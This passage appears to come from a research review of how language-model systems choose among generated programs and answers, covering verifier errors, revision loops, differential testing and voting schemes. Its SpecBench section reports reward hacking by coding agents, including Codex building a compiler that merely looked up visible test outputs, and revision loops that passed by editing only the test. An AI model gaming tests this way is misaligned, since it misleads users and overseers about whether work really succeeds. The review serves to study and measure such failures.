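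The same pattern appears in mathematics, where people did the checking instead of extra tests. Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, grouped problems by how many attempts a model needed before one passed an automatic verifier, then had human experts re-examine a random sample of the passing solutions. The experts found 28 per cent of them wrong when two attempts were enough, 35 per cent when it took three or four, and 49 per cent when it took five to eight. Rao and colleagues attribute such cases to lucky guesses, where faulty reasoning reaches the right final answer. Many of these errors would therefore not matter to a user who only wants the answer. Two language models also judged the solutions and found the same trend but far fewer errors. Qwen2.5-72B rejected only 12.6 per cent in the hardest group.

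These results concern differences between tasks. A system that can decline to answer can use the attempt number to judge which of its answers to distrust. The attempt number doesn't help it choose between two passing candidates for the same task, because the order of independent draws carries no information.

### Asking the verifier again

If drawing more candidates doesn't help, a system might do more checking instead. Rerunning deterministic tests gives the same result, but a language model judge may give a different verdict each time, and the system can take the majority of several verdicts.

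*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* works out when this helps. Let T₁ and F₁ be the rates at which a single call accepts correct and wrong candidates, and Tₖ and Fₖ the rates for a majority of k calls. With many draws, k calls lower the chance that an accepted candidate is correct exactly when

$$\frac{F_k}{F_1} > \frac{T_k}{T_1}$$

Repeated calls hurt when the majority vote raises the acceptance rate of wrong candidates by a larger factor than that of correct ones.

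This can happen because a majority vote amplifies whatever most calls already conclude. In the paper's example, 60 per cent of wrong answers are persuasive and fool the judge in 75 per cent of calls, while the rest fool it in only 5 per cent. A single call therefore accepts 47 per cent of wrong answers, and the majority of a very large number of calls accepts 60 per cent. Suppose the judge always accepts 90 per cent of correct answers and always rejects the other 10 per cent, so that repeated calls don't change which correct answers it accepts. With p = 0.4, majority voting then lowers the chance that an accepted answer is correct from 56 to 50 per cent. But if each call instead accepts any correct answer with probability 0.6, the majority of a very large number of calls accepts all correct answers, and the chance rises from 46 to 53 per cent.

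Both cases occur in real data. The paper used verdicts from eight language-model judges on answers by Llama 3.1 70B, and treated each call as picking one of the eight verdicts at random. On MATH-500, which contains competition mathematics problems, a third of the 11,015 wrong answers passed at least six of the eight judges. Going from one call to nine raised the acceptance of wrong answers by 5 per cent and of correct answers by 3 per cent, and final accuracy hardly changed. On GPQA, which contains graduate-level science questions, nine calls cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised that of correct answers by 7 per cent. Accuracy improved by 1.2 percentage points with four candidates and by 4.8 with 64.

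So extra calls are worth paying for when the judges' mistakes are scattered, and close to worthless when the judges share them. A small labelled sample is enough to tell which case applies. (Picking the single highest score that a learned critic gives across many candidates carries a separate risk, which belongs to the section on critics.)

### Search that learns from test results

The formulas above assume that the model writes each candidate without knowing how the earlier ones did, but in a search it sees those results and revises in response. Suppose a program for the median task fails on [3, 1, 2]. A fresh draw from the original request might be right or wrong, but it wouldn't be tailored to that list. A revision might repair the whole function, or it might just add a special case for [3, 1, 2]. Either would pass the test, and the model is far more likely to write the special case once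 it has seen the test, so f in effect rises as the search goes on.

Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench*, used 449 real software issues to measure how often patches that pass model-written tests fail hidden ones. Open issues rarely come with tests, so repair systems often have a model write some from the issue description. The researchers took one patch and one generated test per issue. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 229 patches passed their generated test at the first attempt, but 50 of these (22 per cent) failed the benchmark's hidden tests.

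A revision loop then ran on the other 220 issues for up to 15 rounds each. In each round, a model read the logs, decided whether the patch or the test was at fault, and rewrote that one. The loop produced passing patches for 22 issues, but 14 of those patches (64 per cent) failed the hidden tests. Of the eight that succeeded, one had been correct before the loop began, and the loop broke two other correct patches, so the net gain was only five issues.

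One of the failures concerns a bug in Django, a web framework, whose administration pages showed JSON data in Python's notation, with single quotes instead of double quotes. The generated test used one simple value. The revised patch converted values to JSON and showed an empty placeholder whenever the conversion failed. It passed the generated test but failed the hidden tests, which include a value that JSON cannot represent and that the page should still display in Python's notation.

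Ahmed and colleagues hid the test from the model during revision to make overfitting harder. They then removed the extra hints, such as which line probably contained the bug, so the model learned little more than that the test had not yet passed.

| What the model saw | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: brought to a pass | Of these, failed hidden tests | GPT-4o: brought to a pass | Of these, failed hidden tests |
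|---|---|---|---|---|
| The test and the hints | 22 | 14 (64%) | 22 | 13 (59%) |
| The hints only | 18 | 13 (72%) | 17 | 12 (71%) |
| Neither | 14 | 8 (57%) | 16 | 11 (69%) |

When the model had less information, fewer patches passed, but those that did were about as likely to be wrong. The counts are too small for the differences between rows to mean much, but the table suggests that seeing the test's text is not the main reason wrong patches pass. Repeated attempts against a pass-or-fail signal may be enough to produce them.

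Two other causes are possible. The revised patches probably come from harder tasks, as with the repaired security programs in the previous section, so some of the jump from 22 to 64 per cent would have appeared with fresh draws too. The generated tests could also be wrong, and revising a patch until it passes a wrong test can make the patch worse. In three of Claude's 22 cases, the loop reached a pass by changing only the test.

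Revision must be compared with fresh draws on the same tasks to separate its effect from that of hard tasks. Rykhtik (2026) made this comparison in *Verification-Gated Redraw and Repair for Local Small Language Models*, using only two small models and 72 Python, database and shell tasks. When the public checks rejected a model's first answer, the model made one fresh attempt and, separately, one repair based on the error report. For Ornith 1.5 9B, the fresh attempt raised final accuracy from 51.4 to 59.7 per cent, and repair raised it to 52.8 per cent. For Gemma 4 E4B, the fresh attempt raised it from 55.6 to 62.5 per cent, and repair raised it to 63.9 per cent. None of the differences was statistically significant, so neither method has shown an advantage.

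The clearer result is that the public checks accepted 54 of Ornith's first answers, of which 17 were wrong. A system that retries only after a rejection would not retry those 17, so even perfect retries could not have raised its score above 76.4 per cent. But the checks were unusually weak. For 16 of the 40 Python tasks, they confirmed only that the code would load and define the right function.

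### SpecBench: long programs and near-perfect visible scores

The tasks so far take from a few lines of code to a modest patch. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) has 30 much longer tasks, in which an agent must build a whole system from a written specification. The smallest is a JSON parser, whose reference solution has about 1,500 lines, and the largest is an operating-system kernel, with about 110,000.

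Each task has two test suites. The visible tests check one feature at a time. For a database, one test might select rows, another join two tables and a third group the results. The hidden tests combine those features, as real use would, in a single query that joins, groups and filters. The specification covers everything in the hidden suite, and the reference solution passes both. Zhao and colleagues take the visible pass rate minus the hidden pass rate and call it the reward hacking gap. (Reward hacking means raising a score without achieving what the score was meant to measure.)

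The experiments used three coding agents: OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.6, and the open-source OpenCode with several other models. Each agent worked inside an outer search loop. The Linear loop revises a single program repeatedly. Autoresearch does the same but keeps the best-scoring version so far. AIDE grows a tree of versions and usually builds on the one with the highest visible score.

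Visible scores came close to 100 per cent almost everywhere, so they could no longer distinguish the agents. The hidden scores differed widely.

- **Code size.** The gap at the 90th percentile, meaning the gap that only the worst tenth of runs exceeded, grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution. (The paper's abstract gives 28.) The worst gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000. Length is a rough predictor all the same, with an R² of 0.21.
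- **Model.** Models with better scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, had smaller gaps, but even the strongest models had one. Claude Code's gap was between 43 and 48 points under all three search loops.
- **Search loop.** No loop was best for every agent. Codex had its highest hidden score with AIDE and its largest gap with Autoresearch, while OpenCode had its largest gap with AIDE.
- **Search steps.** The gap did not close as the search continued. The typical gap increased late in the run for Codex and Claude Code, and the worst cases often became worse.

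In an earlier study, included as an appendix, Zhao and colleagues found a stronger trend with search length. Agents tried to speed up GPU kernels, the small programs that do the heavy arithmetic on graphics processors. The visible score was a kernel's speed when run alone, and the real measure was the speed of a full training run that used it. At step 10, the share of tasks that improved on the visible score was 26.4 percentage points higher than the share that improved on the real measure. By step 100, the gap had grown to 57.8 points.

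In one striking case, Codex, running under AIDE, built a C compiler that looked up answers instead of translating programs. It contained a 2,900-line table of the visible test programs and their expected outputs, which Codex had computed in advance with an existing compiler. It passed 97 per cent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53 per cent of the visible tests and 43 per cent of the hidden ones. AIDE selected the lookup table because its visible score was higher. A tie-breaker could not have prevented this, because the two scores were different. The system would have needed to reject such programs before comparing scores.

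### Does the gap measure gaming or unfinished work?

A positive gap can appear even when an agent has not gamed the visible tests, because a test that combines several features is harder to pass than a test of one. Suppose such an agent writes a program that handles each feature correctly 95 per cent of the time, with independent errors. The program will pass 95 per cent of single-feature tests and about 81 per cent of tests that combine four features, a gap of 14 points. Zhao and colleagues' view that any positive gap is a sign of gaming is therefore hard to accept as it stands.

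Their inspection of the programs also supports this. Deliberate exploits like the lookup table were rare. The more common problem was what they call feature isolation, in which each feature works separately but the features don't share information. In one database, the grouping code could not find columns that the joining code had added. The program passed every visible test but only 35 per cent of the hidden ones, and the researchers accept that this was not deliberate.

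A compiler that was never tuned to SpecBench also shows a gap between visible and hidden tests. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote Claude's C Compiler under human supervision, using a well-known suite of over 900 test programs for the GCC compiler. It passed 97.8 per cent of SpecBench's visible compiler tests and 83.3 per cent of the hidden ones. Nearly all of the difference came from invalid programs that it should have rejected, such as one that calls a function with too many arguments. This is a serious omission, but "gaming" is a poor description of it, because the GCC suite contains only valid programs and nobody had tested whether the compiler rejected invalid ones.

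The gap between visible and hidden test scores can grow during a search even when the program improves. If a program goes from 50 to 100 per cent on the visible tests and from 40 to 60 per cent on the hidden ones, its gap grows from 10 points to 40. A small gap doesn't always mean a program is good, since some compilers in the study had a gap of zero because they didn't work at all.

If the gap came mainly from missing tests, adding them should close it. Zhao and colleagues tried this by giving agents visible tests that combine features. On the SQL database task, the gap fell from 35 points to 9, although that task has only 11 hidden tests, so each is worth about nine points. On the C compiler task, the gap grew by 25 points, and on several others it barely changed. Better tests seem to help when an agent could have written the right program but had no signal to do so, but they can't give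 an agent an ability it lacks.

An unfinished program and a dishonest one are both false passes, and SpecBench is good evidence that false passes become common as programs get longer. The distinction matters less for choosing among passing candidates than for choosing a remedy. A reviewer can spot a lookup table by reading the code, but the only sure way to find features that don't work together is to try them together.

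### Keeping the selection score out of the search

Selecting on a numeric score doesn't always increase this kind of failure. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a system that repeatedly rewrites the code of an AI research agent. Each version of the agent works on machine-learning and programming tasks, guided by public scores. The system then grades its final solutions on data the agent never sees, and keeps a rewrite only if this private grade improves. Over eight days, the system tried 99 rewrites and kept seven.

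The researchers then tested three versions of the agent on GPU kernels, a type of task not used in the selection. They counted a kernel as a hack if it ran more than 1.02 times as fast as the original in isolation, but crashed or lost over half of that gain in a real training run. The hack rate was 55 per cent for the original agent, 39 per cent for an intermediate version and 32 per cent for the final one. An agent that the company's engineers had developed over two years had a rate of 39 per cent.

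With only 38 test cases, the final agent's lead over the engineers' agent is about three kernels, and the fall from 55 to 32 per cent is about nine. Some of the counted hacks may be real improvements, because a kernel does only part of the work in a training run and a real gain can shrink when the rest of the run stays the same. Srikanth and colleagues don't know which rewrites caused the decline. One possible cause is text that the final agent adds to every request for code, with a reminder that a private test will score the solution and an instruction to prefer robust approaches.

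The private grade probably mattered as well. About a quarter of the rewrites that ran properly but that the system rejected had beaten the current best agent on the public scores. A system that selected on those scores would have kept them. AIDE had no separate check when it chose the lookup table over the working compiler, because it used the same tests to guide its search and to pick the winner.

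## Can new tests separate the tied candidates?

When the available tests can't rank the candidates, a system can write more tests. Most new tests won't help, because tied candidates usually produce the same output on them too. A new test helps only if it uses a distinguishing input and the system can tell which output is right. Software engineers have long looked for bugs in compilers and databases with *differential testing*, which runs several implementations of one specification on the same input and checks where their outputs differ. This method suits a pool of candidates well because they are all attempts at the same request.

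### How differential testing works

1. Take two candidates that pass every visible test.
2. Search for a valid input on which their outputs differ.
3. Work out the correct output for that input, and discard any candidate that gives a different one.
4. Repeat with the remaining candidates until the search finds no more differences.

In the median example, program A is correct and program B goes wrong on even-length lists. If a script generates random lists of one to ten numbers from a wide range, A and B will give different answers on about half of them. On [1, 2, 3, 10], A returns 2.5 and B returns 3. The request specifies the mean of the two middle values, so B can be eliminated.

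Steps 2 and 3 are separate problems, because finding a difference between programs doesn't show which one is right. Majority voting can also pick the wrong answer. On the same list, B and D both return 3, which is the most common answer but is incorrect.

Because B and D make the same mistake, a search that compared only those two would find no difference between them and would not reveal the mistake. When candidates agree on every input tried, it can mean that they are all correct, that they share an error, or that the search missed the inputs on which they differ.

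The input must also be valid. On the list ["a", "b"], A fails because it can't divide text by two, while B returns "b". The task is about numbers, so this difference shouldn't count against A.

### Finding a distinguishing input

The simplest method is to generate random inputs, but many tasks have rules that random data would break. A contest problem might require a square matrix whose rows all increase. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Powered Test Case Generation for Detecting Tricky Bugs*, asked GPT-3.5 for inputs directly and found that 40.1 per cent broke the rules. Their tool, AID, instead asks the model for a short Python script that generates inputs, so the model only has to translate each rule into code. On C++ contest programs, this change raised the share of AID's bug reports that were genuine from about 60 to 76 per cent.

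A *coverage-guided fuzzer* makes small random changes to existing inputs, records which parts of the program each new input runs, and keeps the inputs that reach new parts as starting points for further changes. This finds rare branches that a purely random generator would miss because it takes no account of the program it is testing.

Coverage is an imperfect guide to differences between candidates, though. In *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) fuzz one candidate and run all the others on the resulting inputs. They argue that it shouldn't matter much which candidate they fuzz, because all of them implement the same request, but the median example suggests that it can matter. A has separate code for odd and even lengths, so a fuzzer running A would keep a list of each kind. B has no such branch, so any list runs all of its code, and a fuzzer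 running B would have no reason to keep one with an even length.

A fuzzer can instead look directly for differences between candidates. In program repair, this idea goes back to *Crash-Avoiding Program Repair* (Gao, Mechtaev and Roychoudhury, 2019). Its tool, Fix2Fit, generates patches and the tests that separate them in one process. An earlier tool, DiffTGen, compared patches one at a time with the original faulty program. Fix2Fit groups patches that behave alike on all tests so far. It favours new tests that split these groups, even if they reach no new code, and spends more time on variations of those tests. It discards any patch that crashes the program or triggers a memory-safety check.

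Gao and colleagues give the example of a bug in FFmpeg, a video library, which could write past the end of a block of memory while decoding an image. The code stopped if the remaining space was less than the image width plus 3, but the correct limit was the width plus 4. A repair tool produced 1,807 patches that passed the original tests, and the paper follows eight of them. Two new tests made three of the eight crash. Of the other five, two match the developers' fix and three are too strict, rejecting valid images that have exactly enough space. The correct and strict patches behave differently on a third test, but none of them crashes, so Fix2Fit has to keep all five. Someone who knew that decoding should continue in that case could remove the three wrong patches.

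Across 81 bugs in six C projects, Fix2Fit ruled out more patches than AFL, a standard coverage-guided fuzzer, given the same 24 hours. For FFmpeg, it ruled out 61 per cent of patches, compared with 52 per cent for AFL. The averages for the six projects ranged from 28 to 95 per cent.

The third approach is to show a language model both programs and ask for an input that separates them. *Mokav* (Etemadi, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2024) also gives the model a description of each program and an example input on which they agree. It runs both programs on that example and reports a variable value that occurs in only one of them. If none of the model's ten suggested inputs separates the programs, the tool reports what happened when it ran one of them and asks again, for up to ten rounds.

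Mokav was tested on 1,535 pairs of Python programs from Codeforces, a contest site, each pairing an author's last wrong submission with their first accepted one. With GPT-3.5, Mokav found a distinguishing input for 58.9 per cent of pairs in the first round and 81.7 per cent after ten rounds. Pynguin, a conventional test generator, found one for 4.9 per cent, and a simpler prompting method for 37.3 per cent. However, these baselines had less information than Mokav, since neither was given both programs or the example input while generating tests.

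The example input mattered most. Removing it, along with the execution data that depends on it, reduced success to 26.3 per cent, mainly because the model lacked information about the input format. Removing only the execution data lowered success by about two points. GPT-4o reached 85.5 per cent with the full method.

For about 12 per cent of pairs, no configuration found a difference. Most of these pairs needed exact arithmetic. In one, the only change was from `int(n / k)` to `n // k`. Both divide and drop the remainder, but the first uses a decimal approximation that can be wrong for very large numbers. Success also fell as programs got longer, from 96 per cent for the shortest tenth to 72 per cent for the longest. Current models would probably do better, but a failed search would still be hard to interpret when a system is choosing among its own candidates, because they aren't known to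 differ, as the pairs in this dataset were.

### Deciding which output is right

Some wrong outputs are recognisable without a specification. A video decoder should never overwrite memory, so Fix2Fit can treat any crash as an error. This check is reliable but catches little besides crashes. It would never reject B, which runs without crashing and returns a plausible number.

A person can often supply the expected output when the program can't. In the median example, the system could ask the user whether [1, 2, 3, 10] should give 2.5 or 3, and the answer "2.5" would leave only A. Asking the user also helps when the request is ambiguous, because a second model might misread it in the same way as the first. Gao and colleagues estimate that five to ten expected outputs would let Fix2Fit rule out 93 per cent of patches. They didn't collect those outputs from people, but assumed that whenever a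 test split a group of patches, only one of the resulting groups was right. The figure therefore measures how well the tests divide the patches, not how well people answer.

A system can ask a model, instead of a person, to predict the correct output. Liu and colleagues tried this with GPT-3.5 on faulty programs that had passed all their existing tests. When a C++ program failed one of the model's tests, the program was at fault only 6.3 per cent of the time. The other failures came from bad tests, mostly ones with a wrong expected output. GPT-3.5 is an old model, but its errors are only part of the problem. Programs that have passed their existing tests, as tied candidates have, usually fail on few inputs, so even a modest rate of wrong predictions can produce more false alarms than correct ones.

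Choosing between two outputs is easier than predicting one. *ExPairT-LLM* (Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen, 2026) selects a program by giving a model two kinds of question. In the first, the model judges whether two programs are equivalent and, if not, provides an input that separates them. In the second, it sees two sets of outputs for the same inputs and chooses the set that fits the task better. The method first groups the candidates by their outputs on some initial inputs. It compares every pair of groups and keeps the group that wins most often, so one bad answer doesn't necessarily decide the result. It then looks for differences within the winning group and repeats the process.

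In one example, the task is to return the length of a string. One program does this and another always returns 6, so they agree on "Banana". The model generates "Apple" as a new input, and running both programs on it confirms that they differ. This check can't catch cases where the model wrongly labels two programs equivalent.

On four code benchmarks, this method's rate of choosing a correct program was on average 16.6 percentage points higher than that of CodeT, which relies on agreement between programs and generated tests, and 13.0 points higher than that of B4, a newer method. The questions about equivalence contributed 7.7 points, and the choices between outputs contributed 24.6. This suggests that judging outputs was the more valuable step, but 7.7 points understates the value of finding differences because the initial inputs had already separated many of the programs. The method also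 assumes that at least one candidate is correct, so it returns a program even when all of them are wrong.

AID uses a model to repair a program that passes its tests, keeps the repaired versions that also pass, and runs them all on new inputs. If a repaired version gives a different output from the original, AID treats the repaired version's output as correct, even if most versions agree with the original. Liu and colleagues reason that the repairs seldom introduce new errors but often leave the original one in place.

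With two versions and no other changes, replacing a majority vote with this rule raised the share of bug reports that were genuine from 27 to 60 per cent. But every program in the test set was faulty, so the result doesn't show how the rule treats a correct one. If AID checked program A from the median example, and the other versions were B and D, it would take 3 as the right answer for [1, 2, 3, 10] and report a bug in A. This could happen often in a tied pool where many candidates are correct.

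### S\* and the contribution of debugging

*S\** (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) was an early system to use distinguishing inputs to choose among a language model's programs. It draws 16 programs per task and revises each one up to twice if it fails a public test. It then groups the programs by their outputs on generated inputs. For each pair of groups, the system takes one program from each, and a model writes inputs intended to make their outputs differ. The system runs both programs on those inputs, and the model chooses the better one after seeing the outputs. The system submits a random program from the group with the most wins.

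On 511 contest problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark, Qwen2.5-Coder 32B solved 47.4 per cent with a single attempt and 70.1 per cent with S\*. Generating 16 programs and choosing one from the largest group, without revising any, solved 55.9 per cent, and debugging a single program solved 59.5 per cent. Neither baseline combines many candidates with debugging, so these figures don't show how much of S\*'s lead came from better selection.

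### Selection by typical behaviour

The method of He and colleagues, published in May 2026, needs no model to choose the winner. It draws 18 programs, fuzzes one of them for a minute, and runs all 18 on the resulting inputs. The distance between two programs is the share of inputs on which they behave differently:

$$d(p_i,p_j)=\frac{\text{inputs on which } p_i \text{ and } p_j \text{ differ}}{\text{inputs on which both ran}}$$

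The method divides the programs into two clusters by these distances and picks the larger one. It submits that cluster's *medoid*, the program with the smallest total distance to the others in it. This is a form of voting that also counts partial agreement.

On LiveCodeBench, the method raised GPT-4o mini's score from 40.9 to 54.4 per cent and GPT-5 nano's from 88.5 to 91.2. On a later set of problems, GPT-5 nano rose from 82.5 to 87.1 per cent. The researchers also ran a version of S\* without public tests. It scored 47.7 per cent with GPT-4o mini and 44.2 with Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, which scored 47.4 with a single attempt. The version they describe scores programs by how often their outputs match instead of asking a model to compare them, so these results don't cleanly test the S\* selection step. With GPT-4o mini, this version took 9.9 hours, compared with 22 minutes for the new method.

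Most of the gain came from choosing a typical program. With GPT-4.1 nano, a single attempt solved 47.4 per cent of problems. Choosing the medoid of all 18 programs solved 53.4 per cent. Dividing the programs into two clusters before choosing added only one more percentage point.

He and colleagues also gave the inputs and outputs to a judge model, GPT-4.1 mini, which either scored programs one at a time or compared them in pairs.

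| Model that wrote the programs | Clustering | Judge scores each program | Judge compares pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 46.4% | 50.9% | 49.1% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 65.4% | 65.4% | 66.2% |
| GPT-5 nano | 86.6% | 86.5% | 85.3% |

The judge clearly helped only when a weaker model had written the programs. This is expected if a judge tends to miss the errors it would make itself, but three models are too few to establish a pattern.

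These figures don't measure tie-breaking, because the researchers switched off the public tests for every method. Some of the programs that clustering removed would have failed those tests anyway, so the method could help much less among candidates that all pass. More of the remaining errors would also be shared by many candidates. The researchers acknowledge that the method can confidently choose a wrong program if most candidates are based on the same misunderstanding or the request is ambiguous.

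### BACE: adding tests only when candidates tie

*BACE* (Silva and Perera, 2026) comes closer to addressing the problem of ties. Its system develops a set of programs and a set of tests together over ten rounds. It treats the public examples as certain and every generated test as possibly wrong. Each program and each generated test has a *belief*, an estimated probability of being correct, which the system updates after running the programs against the tests. Passing a test raises the belief in a program more when the belief in that test is high. The belief in a generated test also rises or falls depending on which programs pass it.

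The system looks for inputs that distinguish two programs only if both have passed and failed exactly the same tests. It shows a model both programs and the tests they pass, and asks it to write a script that generates random inputs. If the programs produce different outputs for one of these inputs, the system adds two tests, one expecting each output, without deciding which is right. At least one of these tests must be wrong.

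The rival tests can't break the tie by themselves. Each of the two programs passes one test and fails the other, so if both tests are believed equally at the start, the programs gain equal support. The tie breaks only when results from other programs make one test more credible. This is in effect a vote weighted by belief in each program, and programs that share a mistake can still outvote a correct one. For example, if A, B, C and D were believed equally at the start, B and D would support the test expecting 3 for [1, 2, 3, 10], and only A would support the test expecting 2.5.

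On 80 recent LiveCodeBench problems, BACE solved 72.5 per cent with GPT-OSS-120B. The best competing system, CodeSIM, solved 67.5 per cent, and a single attempt solved 57.5 per cent. With GPT-5 mini, BACE solved 66.7 per cent and CodeSIM 64.2 per cent, a difference within the variation between runs.

An ablation on the 37 hardest problems includes a small, direct comparison with random choice among passing candidates. With GPT-OSS-120B, a program sampled from those that passed the public examples was correct 29.7 per cent of the time. Choosing the one that also passed the most generated tests raised this to 33.3 per cent, a gain of little more than one problem. Revising the programs against a fixed set of tests raised it to 44.1 per cent, and the full system, which also revises the tests, reached 49.6 per cent. Revising the tests adds several other kinds of new test along with the distinguishing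 tests, so the separate contribution of the distinguishing tests is unknown.

### How reliable are generated tests?

In *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity*, Hu (2026) directly measured the reliability of generated tests. The July study drew five programs per problem from Qwen3.6-35B on LiveCodeBench, repeated this with three random seeds, and compared several selection methods on the same 2,888 pools.

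| Selection method | Correct | Gain over first program | Wrong choices fixed | Correct choices spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First program drawn | 72.3% | – | – | – |
| Generated tests | 75.0% | 2.7 points | 80 | 2 |
| Public tests | 80.5% | 8.1 points | 235 | 0 |
| Perfect selector | 84.1% | 11.7 points | 339 | 0 |

Hu also checked each test verdict against the official grade. The public tests classified 93 per cent of the programs correctly and the generated tests 53 per cent. Roughly 72 per cent of the programs were correct, so accepting every program would have been more accurate than using the generated tests. The generated tests must therefore have failed to accept many correct programs. Even so, they almost never caused the system to replace a correct program with an incorrect one, because it kept the first program whenever no candidate passed.

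The study names two reasons why generated tests did worse than public ones. Some problems had no generated tests, and some generated tests gave wrong verdicts. It doesn't divide the gap between them, but its counts allow a rough estimate. In a log of 2,705 pools:

- 618 pools (23 per cent) had no generated tests.
- 1,118 pools (41 per cent) had tests, but no candidate passed them.
- 969 pools (36 per cent) had at least one candidate that passed, so the tests could guide the choice.

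About 16 per cent of the 2,705 pools, or roughly 430, had no correct candidate. Even if all of these were among the 1,118 pools where nothing passed, nearly 700 pools had a correct program that failed the generated tests. Most of these failures probably came from wrong expected outputs, though invalid inputs or time limits could also cause them. Faulty tests were therefore at least about as common as missing tests.

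It is harder to tell how much of the effect on selection came from missing tests and how much from faulty ones. Public tests corrected the choice in 235 pools, 155 more than generated tests did. If 23 per cent of those 235 pools had no generated tests, missing tests would account for about 54 of the 155, or roughly a third. The rest would come from generated tests that rejected correct programs or were too weak to reject wrong ones. This assumes that tests were missing equally often on all problems. If they were missing more often on hard ones, missing tests would account for a larger share.

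Hu describes the public tests as a partial answer key and an upper limit on what a deployed system could expect, since they may overlap with the tests used for grading. Most systems already filter their candidates with public tests, so a tie-breaker could not add the 8.1 points gained that way. The public tests fixed 235 of the 339 pools that selection could fix. The remaining 104 make up 3.6 per cent of all pools, which is the most a perfect tie-breaker could have added. The generated tests' gain of 2.7 points doesn't show how many of these remaining pools they would fix, because Hu applied them to all five programs and not only to those that had passed the public tests.

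## Is the answer most candidates agree on the right one?

Generated tests often fail because the model predicts the wrong expected output. A system can avoid predicting outputs by running all the candidates on some new inputs, grouping them by the outputs they give, and submitting one from the largest group. The inputs have to be new because candidates that pass the same visible tests already agree on those. The previous section covered how to find inputs that split the candidates, and this one covers whether the largest group is usually right.

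### Counting outputs

With several new inputs, two programs belong to the same group only if their outputs match on every input. In the median example, this rule picks B or D over A.

*Self-consistency* applies the same rule to tasks where the output is an answer instead of a program. The system samples several lines of reasoning and submits the most common final answer.

*UCoder* (2025) argues for agreement on the grounds that "correctness is singular while incorrectness is diverse". All correct programs give the same output, but wrong ones can fail in many ways. Suppose 30 per cent of the passing candidates for a task are correct, and the other 70 per cent are spread evenly over ten different wrong outputs, so that each wrong output has a 7 per cent share. Choosing a candidate at random succeeds 30 per cent of the time, while choosing the most common output almost always succeeds if there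 are enough candidates.

Now suppose the 70 per cent all share one wrong output.

| Candidates voting | Random choice is correct | Vote is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 5 | 30% | 16% |
| 11 | 30% | 8% |
| 21 | 30% | 3% |

If the model usually takes "median" to mean the larger middle value, most draws in the median example will behave like B and D, and more draws will make the wrong result more certain.

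With many draws, voting succeeds on nearly every task where the correct group is the largest and fails on nearly every other task. In mixed pools, its gain over random choice is the share of those pools where the correct group is the largest, minus r, the average share of correct candidates. If r is 60 per cent, voting gains ten percentage points when the correct group is the largest in 70 per cent of mixed pools, and loses ten when it is the largest in only half.

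Filtering by visible tests probably makes this balance worse, as with He and colleagues' clustering, because more of the remaining errors are shared. This is an inference, and most of the experiments below used voting over unfiltered pools.

The argument for voting also assumes a single right output. If a task accepts any valid route through a maze, correct programs may return different routes and split into many small groups, while programs that share a mistake form one large group.

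### CodeT's score

*CodeT* (2022) combines agreement among programs with generated tests. A model writes tests with expected outputs, and the system runs every program on every test. Programs that pass exactly the same tests form a group. If $S_x$ is the set of programs in the group and $S_y$ the set of tests they pass, the group's score is

$$f(S) = |S_x|\,|S_y|$$

The system submits any program from the group with the highest score. A wrong test does little harm unless a large group passes it.

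*B⁴* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2024) illustrates CodeT's rule with the task of adding two numbers. There are four programs and five generated tests, two of which have wrong expected outputs. The two correct programs pass the three correct tests, so their group scores 2 × 3 = 6. One wrong program passes two correct tests and both wrong ones, so it scores 1 × 4 = 4. The other wrong program passes two tests and scores 1 × 2 = 2. Counting passed tests alone would select the wrong program that passes four tests, but CodeT selects a correct one.

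CodeT's groups are coarser than groups based on outputs, because two programs that fail the same test with different outputs can still be in the same group.

In a tied pool, the score can also come close to a plain count of programs. Candidates that pass every visible test will probably pass most generated tests too, and those tests add equally to every group's $|S_y|$. Suppose a model writes 23 correct tests for the median task, 20 with odd-length lists and three with even-length lists, and B and D fail only the last three. A passes all 23 and scores 1 × 23 = 23. B and D score 2 × 20 = 40 as a group, so CodeT selects one of them, although A is the only program that passes every test. If the score counted only the three tests that B and D fail, A would score 3 and the other group would score 0. A system that uses CodeT as a tie-breaker should therefore consider dropping the tests that all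 the serious contenders pass.

Writing more tests is another option, but it can take a lot of compute. *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning* (2026) allows CodeT up to 500 generated tests per problem on HumanEval+, but only 100 on LiveCodeBench, where longer problems mean that generating tests takes much more compute.

BACE, the system from the previous section that develops programs and tests together, has a safeguard against false consensus. As Silva and Perera explain, if a group of agreeing programs fails a public example, BACE lowers its confidence in both the programs and the generated tests that support them. This can stop a wrong group from taking over during the search, but it can't help once the candidates tie, because B and D pass every public example.

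### B4's probabilities

CodeT's formula is a rule of thumb. Multiplying the number of programs by the number of tests is reasonable, but so would be many other combinations. Chen and colleagues instead ask which programs and tests are most likely to be correct, given the full table of passes and failures. If E is that table, x lists which programs are correct and y lists which tests are correct, Bayes' rule gives

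$$P(x,y \mid E) \propto P(E \mid x,y)\,P(x)\,P(y)$$

The best choice is the combination of x and y with the highest probability. Calculating it requires three assumptions.

The first assumption is that all correct programs pass the same tests, and that those are the correct tests. The second is that whether one program or test is correct is independent of whether any other is. The third is that a wrong program's chance of passing a test depends only on whether the test is correct, with one fixed probability for correct tests and another for wrong ones.

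These two probabilities are unknown, as are the overall shares of correct programs and correct tests. B4, the practical version of the method, averages over plausible values of all four. The resulting score is built from four Beta functions (standard integrals for unknown probabilities), hence the name B4.

Chen and colleagues tested B4 with five models on three benchmarks. In the hardest cases, where few programs were correct, B4 improved on the best earlier rule by up to 50 per cent and on random choice by up to 246 per cent. These are relative gains from a low base, so the gains in percentage points are much smaller. The average relative gain over the best earlier rule was at most 12 per cent. Judging by the margins Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen reported in their comparison for ExPairT-LLM, B4 beat CodeT by 3.6 percentage points on average.

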